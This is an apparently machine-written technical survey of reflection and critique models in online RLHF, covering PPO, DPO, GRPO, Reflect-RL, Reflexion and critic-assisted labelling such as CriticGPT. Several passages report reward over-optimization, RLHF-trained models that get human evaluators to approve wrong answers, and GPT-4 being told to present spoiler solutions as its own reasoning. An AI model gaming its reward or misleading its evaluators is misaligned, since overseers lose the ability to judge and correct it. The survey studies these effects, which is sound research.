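# Reflection and critique models in online reinforcement learning from human feedback

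## Online RLHF and the jobs a second model can do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most requests, but a person can usually tell which of two answers is better. Developers collect these comparisons, train a separate network to predict them, and then adjust the policy until its answers score well with that network. Some researchers have added a second language model, which may draft a plan before the policy answers or describe the faults in an answer afterwards. What this second model can contribute depends on where its writing enters the process.

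### From comparisons to a reward

Most later work modifies a recipe from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a model to imitate example answers that contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's sampled answers to each prompt. Every pair within a ranking counted as one comparison, so a ranking of nine gave 36. The researchers built a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, then trained it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score.

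The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it sets

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

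The choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. Some of that disagreement comes from taste and some from error. Suppose a user asks for a few lines of Python that remove every expired session from a list. One answer deletes expired sessions while looping over the list. The code is short and reads well, but each deletion moves the next item into the gap and the loop skips it, so when two expired sessions are adjacent, the second stays in the list. A longer answer correctly builds a new list of the valid sessions. A contractor in a hurry may prefer the short answer, and the reward model will learn from that choice as it does from any other.

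With a reward model in hand, the developers train the policy $\pi$ towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference has about 0.14 subtracted from its reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase reward.

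The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates how useful an answer is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish an answer's true usefulness, which nobody observes directly, from the learned reward, which training maximises. The two tend to rise together early on. Over-optimization is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true usefulness falls. For example, if contractors slightly favour short code, a policy will first learn to cut padding, which improves the code, but may then cut the handling of edge cases. Good average accuracy in the reward model gives little protection, because optimization favours the answers that the model overrates, and the policy produces answers unlike any in the comparison data as it changes.

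### PPO, DPO and fresh answers

Ouyang and colleagues optimized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy samples an answer, and the reward model scores it. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward from the prompt and the answer so far. The difference between the score and this prediction is the advantage. PPO makes tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and it clips the updates so that no batch changes the policy much. Without the prediction, a score of 0.7 would make an answer more likely even on a prompt where the policy usually earns 0.9.

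Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss on the policy alone:

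$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

DPO was originally an offline method, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand. PPO is online, meaning that the current policy generates the answers in each batch just before training on them. The DPO loss accepts pairs from any source, so DPO can also be trained online. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* to isolate the effect of how recently the answers were generated. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they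 refreshed the copy of the model that generates answers: after every update, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never. The reward came from an answer checker for mathematics and a reward model for general requests, so no person judged answers during training.

Before training, the model scored 47.4% on the Math500 problem set. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and every schedule that refreshed the generator scored between 57% and 59%. The gap was wider on general requests. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a GPT-4 model as judge, offline DPO won 53% of comparisons, fully online DPO won 83%, and DPO with a refresh every ten updates won nearly 82%. So the answers have to be recent, though not necessarily from the latest version of the policy.

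Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, points to another cause. In his controlled experiments, a key factor behind iterative DPO's lead was its explicit preference model, and an offline method that distils such a model performed comparably. This can't fully explain the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose offline arm had the same scorers as the online ones. I read the two results as evidence that a better judge and fresh answers each help, even without the other.

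Online RLHF can also sample new answers during training without collecting new human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues sampled new answers throughout PPO but scored them with a fixed reward model, trained mostly on comparisons of answers from the supervised models. They noted that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model for mathematics, describes a variant that keeps training its reward model on the policy's latest samples, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy.

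### GRPO, and what happens when every answer fails

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value function's forecast with a simple average. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

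Take four answers to the request about expired sessions, with automatic tests as the source of reward. The first and last build a new list and pass. The middle two delete inside the loop and fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well, and the advantages are +1, -1, -1, +1. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the two answers that passed and lowers it in the two that failed. (Software that computes the standard deviation with three in the denominator instead of four gets ±0.87, with the same effect.)

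If all four answers delete inside the loop, they all get a reward of 0. No answer differs from the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same is true if all four answers pass.

Groups often give no signal because their answers are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of four, that probability is 12.5% when $p = 0.5$ and about 81% when $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to one fixed model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. They calculated that 59% of prompts would give no signal in groups of four, 44% in groups of eight, and 17% in groups of 64. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted no-signal groups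 during a training run on school mathematics, with an answer checker as the reward. Of 800 groups of four, 69% gave no signal, and in most of those every answer was wrong.

Several remedies don't require a written critique. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size to eight, test accuracy after training rose from 28% to 82%. When they kept groups of four but gave every right answer +1 and every wrong answer -1, regardless of the rest of the group, accuracy reached 74%. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples again. Since these small changes can bring large gains, a system that adds a critic should be compared with them, because plain GRPO with groups of four may be a weak baseline.

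Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, observe that one bit per answer carries very little information about what went wrong or how to fix it. Written feedback can locate the error or suggest a repair, and it takes less work to produce than a full demonstration. Marking all four buggy answers -1 makes them less likely but leaves the policy to find the alternative by chance. This matters most on problems where the policy rarely generates a correct answer, because online training can only reinforce what the policy generates. One sentence of feedback, such as "deleting during the loop skips the next item", may be enough for the policy to write a fifth answer that passes, which training can then reinforce.

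### Four models that are easy to confuse

The word "critic" has two meanings in this literature. In older reinforcement learning, the critic is the value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) still uses the word this way when it describes GRPO as doing without "the critic model", meaning a network that outputs numbers. In work on written feedback, and from here on, a critic is a language model that assesses an answer in words. A reflection model also writes text, but it does so before the policy acts.

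| Model | What it reads | What it produces | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | The prompt and the answer so far | A forecast of reward | The baseline for PPO's advantages |
| Reward model | The prompt and a finished answer | A score | The quantity the policy learns to maximise |
| Critic | The prompt and a finished answer | A critique in words, sometimes with a score | Guides a revision, a reward or a human judge |
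| Reflection model | The prompt or current situation | An analysis or plan in words | Becomes part of the policy's input |

A good value function would lower its forecast at the line of the buggy session code where the deletion appears, and a good reward model would give the whole answer a low score, but neither output would contain the reason. A critic can state the reason, but a reflection model runs before the code is written, so it can only warn against the mistake.

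"Single-policy" training means that no second model writes text for the policy or for its judges. A policy that criticises its own draft under a different prompt still counts as one model. The definition does not depend on the number of networks, because RLHF with PPO already involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function. The value function is sometimes only a value head, a small extra output, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but *DeepSeekMath* reports that it is typically close to the policy in size, and saving that memory was a main reason for GRPO.

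### Where the second model can enter

The earliest a reflection model can help is before the policy acts. It reads the request about expired sessions and writes a short plan: build a new list, because removing items during a loop skips some of them. The policy reads the request and the plan, then writes its code. In *Reflect-RL*, Zhou, Du and Li (2024) used a frozen model for this job, with rewards from simulated tasks. On a single question, the reflection model has to guess what the policy is likely to get wrong. In a task with many steps, it can also base its advice on the results of earlier actions.

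A critic can instead come in between a first answer and its revision. In Song and colleagues' method, the policy answers the prompt, a feedback provider (a judge model in their experiments) writes a critique, and the policy tries again after receiving the prompt, its first answer and the critique. The reward for the revision depends on how well it answers the original prompt. Here the critic can see the code, so it can point out that, given one valid session, two expired ones and another valid one, the loop leaves the second expired session in place. The policy then rewrites the function, and the tests pass.

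Users mostly want a good first answer and have no critic at hand, but Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the second answer and did little for the first. One solution is to train on the revision as the target answer to the original prompt. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early version, in which a model writes several revisions from the same feedback, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates it, and developers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions. The policy must also be able to use a critique. In the same paper's test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the two smallest about 1%.

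When the critic supplies the reward, it examines the session code, reasons about adjacent expired items and gives a score, and the policy receives only the score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained policies on scores from language models that reasoned in words first, with a stronger Claude model standing in for the human expert. Reasoning in writing can help the critic notice a bug that a hurried contractor missed. Scores out of 100 also produce fewer ties within a group than pass-or-fail grades, but that benefit comes from the finer scale, and a plain reward model offers it too. The danger is over-optimization, which Ye and Benton saw within a few hundred training steps when they used an unimproved grader.

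Last, a critic can assist the human judge. The contractor again compares the short answer with the long one, but now has a critic's note about adjacent expired sessions. The contractor tries that case, sees the failure and prefers the longer code. The changed preference goes into the reward model's training data and affects the policy through the reward model. This route is slow, and it leaves the decision with a person. It can correct a contractor who overlooked a bug, but it has no obvious use where two contractors simply have different preferences.

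The damage from a second model's mistake depends on the model's role. Suppose its output wrongly states that the code must delete items inside the loop. If the policy receives this as advice, before its first answer or before a revision, code that follows the advice still fails the tests, and training can teach the policy to disregard such advice. If the critic's score is itself the reward, training will push the policy towards the bug, and nothing else in the training process will correct it. If the critic assists a human judge, the outcome depends on whether the judge checks the claim. The protection in the advisory roles is only as good as the independent reward. If a learned reward model replaced the tests and already gave the short code higher scores, code that follows the bad advice could score highly.

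## A frozen reflection model that advises the policy

A language model can use written advice without any training. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts the same task repeatedly and an evaluator scores each attempt. After each failure, a self-reflection model reads the attempt and its score and writes a note about what went wrong, which the actor reads before trying again. The memory holds only the latest one to three notes, and no weights change.

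Reflexion was tested on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, walked to another desk and tried to switch on the lamp there. The reflection included the lamp's location, desk 1, and advice to go there first, and the second attempt succeeded. A hand-written rule stopped the attempt and triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks, while an agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Because the notes can record where things are in one particular room, these results are evidence that reflection improves retries in the same room, but only weak evidence that it would help in a new one.

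The method also needs good feedback and a capable model. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% when it wrote and ran its own tests and reflected on the failures. It still solved 60% with tests but no reflections, and only 52% with reflections but no tests, because it could not determine when its code was already correct and made harmful edits. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, solved 26% of Python problems with or without Reflexion. On a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving.

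Later work found similar limits. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), prompting eight models to reflect raised their pass rates by about 22 percentage points on average, but the models repeated their original failure more often than chance would predict. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Reflex* that because the model that failed also writes the critique, it rarely contradicts a tool result that looks well formed but is wrong.

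### Training data with deliberate mistakes

Reflect-RL trains a policy that reads advice from a separate reflection model. Zhou and colleagues wanted small models that could run locally, so they used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.56 billion parameters. The reflection model writes an analysis before every action, whereas Reflexion writes one only after a whole attempt fails. The reflection model and the policy both start as copies of GPT-2 XL and learn first from GPT-4.

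GPT-4 produces the data by playing through the tasks. At every step it reads the goal, the actions so far and the latest observation, writes a short analysis with a plan, and chooses an action. If the goal is to put a tomato in the microwave, GPT-4 might write that the fridge is a likely place to find one, and then go to the fridge. Because the action follows from the written plan, the policy can learn to act on plans it reads.

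In data from good play, nearly every reflection approves of the previous action. A reflection model trained only on such data would tend to approve of the policy's mistakes too, so Zhou and colleagues added negative examples. At each step of a good trajectory, their program branched off, took a different valid action at random, and had GPT-4 reflect on the result. For file-search tasks, they told GPT-4 that the last command had opened the wrong folder or file, and asked why. For the other tasks, they told it only that earlier actions might contain mistakes. Each branch ended after GPT-4 explained the problem, planned a recovery and chose the next action.

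These examples cover recovery from a single random slip. A policy in training makes other errors, such as following a plausible but wrong plan for several steps, and because the reflection model is frozen, it can't adapt as those errors change. A random action may also be reasonable. If the agent has not yet looked in cabinet 10, opening it is one way to find the tomato. The trained reflection model does sometimes report mistakes that the agent didn't make. In an ALFWorld run that the paper prints in full, it counts leaving a mug in the microwave as a mistake, although the task did not require removing it. It still recommends putting the tomato in the microwave, and the policy does so.

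The finished dataset has $N$ examples. Each contains a state $s_i$, a reflection $R_i$, a numbered list of valid actions $\alpha_i$, and the chosen action $a_i$. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises two separate losses:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_{R}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \hat{R}_\phi\big(R_i \mid s_i\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Loss}_{\pi}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid s_i, R_i, \alpha_i\big)$$

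The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The first loss trains the reflection model, with weights $\phi$, to predict each token of GPT-4's reflection from the state and the tokens before it. The second trains the policy, with weights $\theta$, to predict only the action, given the state, the reflection and the list.

### Online training on a numbered list

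During online training, the frozen reflection model generates a reflection on each new state, and the policy takes both as input and outputs an action. The reflections now come from a small model instead of GPT-4 and are presumably worse, so online training can teach the policy when to disregard them.

After a batch of complete attempts, a policy-gradient update adjusts the policy:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h, R_h, \alpha_h)\,\big]$$

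Here $\eta$ is the step size and $Q_h$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the attempt. In AutoExplore, a file-search environment that Zhou and colleagues built, every step subtracts 1 point, and the attempt ends with +15 for the right file or -15 for the wrong one. A policy that names the right file at its third step gets 12 points from the first step on, 13 from the second and 14 from the third, so the update makes all three actions more likely. If it had named the wrong file, the totals would have been -18, -17 and -16, and the update would have made all three less likely. PPO training was unstable in these environments, with sudden drops in reward, which Zhou and colleagues partly attributed to the value function having trouble learning while the policy changed.

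A small model that writes its own commands often produces invalid ones, such as "take cabinet 10", and the numbered list prevents this. Earlier methods prevented it by computing the probability of every valid action separately, which requires running the whole state through the model once per action. Single-prompt action enumeration puts all the valid actions into one prompt, gives each a label, and blocks every output except a label. The policy then produces exactly one token, which is always a valid choice.

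A typical step has a state of about 500 tokens and about 20 valid actions of 5 tokens each. Zhou and colleagues assume that the compute for a run grows with the square of the input's length. Scoring the actions separately then takes about $20 \times 505^2$, or 5.1 million units. The single prompt takes about $600^2$, or 360,000 units, which is about 14 times less.

Rewards in long tasks can be too rare to learn from. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group fails, because it has nothing to compare. The clearest case is DangerousTaxi, a game in which a driver must pick up a passenger and deliver them. Any invalid move, such as hitting a wall, ends the game, so a policy that acts almost at random rarely completes a delivery. Zhou and colleagues used a curriculum that rewarded an easier milestone first. They trained the policy on a version that gives 20 points for the pickup and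 ends there, then on the full task. Reflect-RL did slightly worse without this first stage.

### What the experiments found

All the rewards came from the environments. The taxi game checks whether the passenger arrives, and ALFWorld checks whether the household task is complete. In AutoExplore the right answer is the file from which GPT-4 had earlier generated the question. No person judged any output during training. Zhou and colleagues report these success rates for GPT-2 XL:

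| Training | AutoExplore, file at depth 1 | AutoExplore, file at depth 2 | Taxi, pickup | Taxi, pickup and drop-off | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4% | 9% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Online RL only | 12% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT and online RL, no reflection | 20% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 66% |
| Reflect-RL without negative examples | 33% | 12% | not run | not run | not run |
| Reflect-RL | 36% | 17% | 58% | 29% | 74% |

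The rise from 6% to 58% on taxi pickups is far too large to be chance variation across the 100 test maps. The evidence from ALFWorld is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues tested four tomato tasks 25 times each, and treating all 100 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about -5 to +21 points for the eight-point gain. Repeated runs of the same four tasks are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

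Another problem is that the paper labels its curves for the drop-off task and for negative examples as single runs. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when repeated from another random start, and testing one trained policy many times does not measure that variation. The taxi gain would probably appear again if training were repeated, but the smaller differences might not.

Negative examples raised success from 33% to 36% at depth 1 and from 12% to 17% at depth 2. The 44 test queries, with ten runs each, are too few to establish a three-point difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of better reflections, because the version without negative examples also left them out of the policy's training data. The policy may have improved because it had seen how to recover from a wrong folder, regardless of what the reflection model wrote.

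Zhou and colleagues also note that their trained GPT-2 XL beat larger open models, including Mistral 7B, which scored 7% on taxi pickups and 0% on ALFWorld. Those models had no training on the tasks and received only basic prompts, so the comparison shows the value of training on a task. The result without reflections is the relevant comparison for judging the reflection model.

### Whether the policy needs the content of the advice

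One experiment changed the reflection model after training and kept the same policy. On taxi pickups, the policy succeeded 55% of the time with reflections from the 0.12-billion-parameter GPT-2 Small, 58% with GPT-2 XL, and 64% with Mistral 7B. All three reflection models had learned from the same GPT-4 data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy adapts easily to advice of different quality and that a more capable reflection model helps. But the policy could not adapt, because its training was over. And with 100 maps per test, the nine-point gap between the smallest and largest models could be due to chance.

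The similar scores have at least two explanations. GPT-2 Small may have learned to give nearly the same advice as the bigger models, which is plausible in a simple game where good advice is just the next direction to drive. Alternatively, the reflections may have little effect on the policy's actions. The 6% score without reflections can't show which explanation is right, because it comes from a different policy that was never given reflections. A direct test would give the trained policy reflections from the wrong map, or meaningless text of the same length, and measure how much its score drops.

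Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran tests of this kind on agents that keep written lessons from past tasks. They corrupted the lessons, swapped in irrelevant ones, or replaced the text with strings of symbols. Success often barely changed, including on ALFWorld. For one system on web tasks, deleting the lessons reduced success but replacing them with symbols mostly did not, so the agents apparently benefited from having some text in that position. Tampering with full records of past attempts, however, reduced success substantially.

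Those agents had fixed weights and no training in how to use the lessons. Reflect-RL's fine-tuning data pair each reflection with the action that follows from it, so its policy is much more likely to use the advice. In the paper's tomato example, the reflections name nearly every next move, such as opening the fridge or going to the microwave, and the policy only has to find the matching number. If most reflections are like this, the frozen model chooses the actions and the policy converts them into numbers. That would explain why the advice helped so much in the taxi game, but would also mean the policy learned less about the task than the success rate suggests.

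### GPT-4's knowledge

Reflect-RL differs from the baseline without reflections in three ways, any of which could have produced the gain. Zhou and colleagues made the baseline by deleting the reflections from the fine-tuning data, so its policy learned from GPT-4's actions but never saw GPT-4's reasons. Reflect-RL was trained on those reasons, had a second set of 1.56 billion weights in which to store them, and processed extra text before each decision.

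The reflections may even contain information that GPT-4 didn't work out itself. For the taxi game and ALFWorld, the instructions told GPT-4 that it might receive "some spoiler information and optimal action" and that it should pretend to have worked them out. On its own, GPT-4 completed none of the taxi drop-offs, while the policy that read reflections distilled from its text completed 29%. Online training may account for some of this difference, but where GPT-4 saw the best move, its reflections presented a known solution as if it came from reasoning. The baseline could copy the same moves, but it had no text connecting them to the map.

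*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar confound in a common recipe for AI feedback, in which a model first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then trains on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage often raised win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by more than ten points. But imitating GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better, and then training on GPT-4's preferences added little. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback came from using a stronger model in the second stage than in the first.

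The parallel with Reflect-RL is only partial, because its baseline did imitate GPT-4's actions. Imitation alone left GPT-2 XL at 7% on taxi pickups, so access to GPT-4's data was not enough. The experiments can't distinguish the benefit of GPT-4's explanations from the benefit of keeping them in a separate model. Testing this would require a single policy that learns from the same reflections and writes its own before each action.

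### When one model did both jobs

Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this with a single model that wrote the reflection and chose the action. They computed the gradient only on the action, but both outputs came from the same weights, so every update to the actions also changed the reflections.

The paper includes two logs of the same AutoExplore question, about why a website plans to change its domain name. At iteration 10, the reflection was a sensible sentence about what a README file usually contains. By iteration 1,204, it was a string of repeated commands, broken up by the word "Explanation". Zhou and colleagues concluded that separate models are simpler to train, because updating the policy then cannot damage the reflections.

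In both logs, though, the model chose to open the README, a reasonable first move. The choice was just as good even when the reflection had collapsed, at least on this easy question with one file in the folder. The paper gives no success rates for the shared model, so we can't tell from it whether the damage to the text reduced performance.

The collapse occurred because the training rewarded the action tokens and included nothing to keep the reflections readable. Zhou and colleagues considered continuing supervised fine-tuning alongside the online updates, which should preserve the reflections, but judged that it would complicate the training. Training could also reward the reflection tokens, so that text that leads to success becomes more likely. Their experiment is therefore evidence against one way of using the same model for both roles, and the broader case for doing so depends on other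 evidence.

Much of the field has since moved to using a single model on ALFWorld. In the protocol that *MileGPO* (2026) follows, one policy writes its reasoning and then its action. Newer reinforcement learning methods achieve success rates well above Reflect-RL's 74%. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 90.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 96.1% with a 7-billion one, and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports 93.65% and 96.30% at the same sizes. These tests cover a much wider range of household tasks than Reflect-RL's four, which all involved tomatoes. Qwen2.5 is also a far better starting model than GPT-2 XL, so the comparison shows that Reflect-RL's results are dated but doesn't show which design is better.

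Other researchers also used two models, but froze the policy and trained the adviser. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a small adviser writes guidance for a larger model and is rewarded according to how well that model then does. The advice starts out vague and becomes specific with training. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the acting model can ask for help when it is uncertain. This arrangement suits a developer who can't change the acting model's weights. It also trains the adviser on whether its advice helps, whereas Reflect-RL's reflection model was trained only to imitate GPT-4.

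### What would have to change for human feedback

In their survey of earlier work, Zhou and colleagues classify RLHF as a bandit problem, which has only one step. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) formalises it the same way, with the usual KL penalty. A single-step problem has no earlier action to review, so a reflection model cannot apply the error correction that the negative examples were meant to teach.

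A conversation provides the missing steps. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the whole conversation so far as the state and the assistant's next message as the action, with rewards from outcomes such as a resolved complaint or a purchase. Suppose the policy answers the request for code that removes expired sessions with the version that deletes inside the loop, and the user replies that one expired session is still there. A reflection model could then trace the complaint to the skipped item, and the policy could read that analysis before writing its second message.

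The reward would then have to come from people's judgements, usually through a reward model. For each turn, with $x$ as the conversation so far, the objective would be

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;R\sim\hat{R}(x),\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,R)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,R)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,R)\big)\Big]$$

The update that Zhou and colleagues describe maximises the environment's reward without a KL penalty. This is reasonable when the environment can check success directly, but a learned reward is prone to over-optimisation. The reference model in a KL penalty should receive the same reflection as the policy. If it received only the conversation, the KL term would penalise the policy for following good advice. The reward model should not receive the reflection, because an answer could then score well for matching the reflection's plan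 while failing the user.

Single-prompt enumeration could not be used, since nobody can list all the possible replies to a message. The policy would write hundreds of tokens per turn instead of one, with a single reward for all of them. This is a harder learning problem than any in the paper, so the results with numbered lists are weak evidence of how well the method would perform.

Negative examples would need another source too. A random valid action is easy to generate in a taxi game, but in chat a random alternative reply may be better than the original. Answers that people rejected in comparisons could serve instead, because someone has judged them worse. Some of those judgements reflect taste, though, and a model asked to explain what was wrong with a rejected answer will usually name a fault even then. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's reflections may not match what people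 would write, and suggest adding human data. The mismatch matters more in chat than in the taxi game, because the teacher's idea of a helpful reply would shape the advice even if the reward came from people.

Finally, Reflect-RL needs its second model at every step, both during and after training, so a chat service would have to run two models for each reply. Dong and colleagues avoid this by using reflections differently. They show a model written rules for recovering from errors, keep the successful attempts, and fine-tune on them with the rules deleted from the input, so the resulting policy has to recover without seeing the rules. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with GRPO to plan before answering beat a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. Prompting the larger model to plan first, without this training, made its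 answers worse. A chat version of Reflect-RL would need to beat a policy like the trained 8-billion-parameter model, which writes its own plans and has learned from the reward which ones lead to better answers.

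## Critics that help people judge answers

A critic can also help the labellers whose judgements train the reward model. It lists possible flaws in an answer, and the labellers decide which are real.

### Errors that labellers miss

The argument for giving human judges a critic is that people overlook mistakes in fluent text and tidy code, so RLHF rewards answers that merely look right. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) made this argument in announcing the company's first critique-writing models.

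In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The reward for reading-comprehension questions came from models of human judgement, and the reward for programming problems came from the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program. Training barely improved correctness, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

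Much of the evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people may be an artefact. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading questions was never given the story. The policy was given only a short extract, which left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

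Critic-assisted labelling can rely on the weaker assumption that labellers miss errors a model can point out. This assumption has better evidence.

### The first test, on summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples, without reinforcement learning.

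Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, assistance raised the share in which labellers found any flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

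A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate, since a labeller who sees eight complaints may accept an invalid one. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. Labellers wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose. The published averages imply about 0.4 per summary with help and 0.2 without.

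The test also differed from the usual labelling task in RLHF, which is to choose between answers. Saunders and colleagues had tried that task first, treating the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a single labeller more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers then moved on to flaw-finding, where they expected an effect to be easier to measure.

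### How CriticGPT learned to review code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, to review harder material, Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family, and its critiques quote parts of the code and comment on each.

CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, so people had to compare critiques. This is difficult when they don't know what is wrong with the code, because an obscure complaint may be right and a critique that looks complete may have missed the worst bug. To solve this, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert the bugs, a step they call tampering.

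A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to introduce a subtle error. In the paper's example, the original code makes a list of `n` separate empty lists. The edited version, `[[]] * n`, makes `n` references to a single list, so adding an item to one entry adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it during a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

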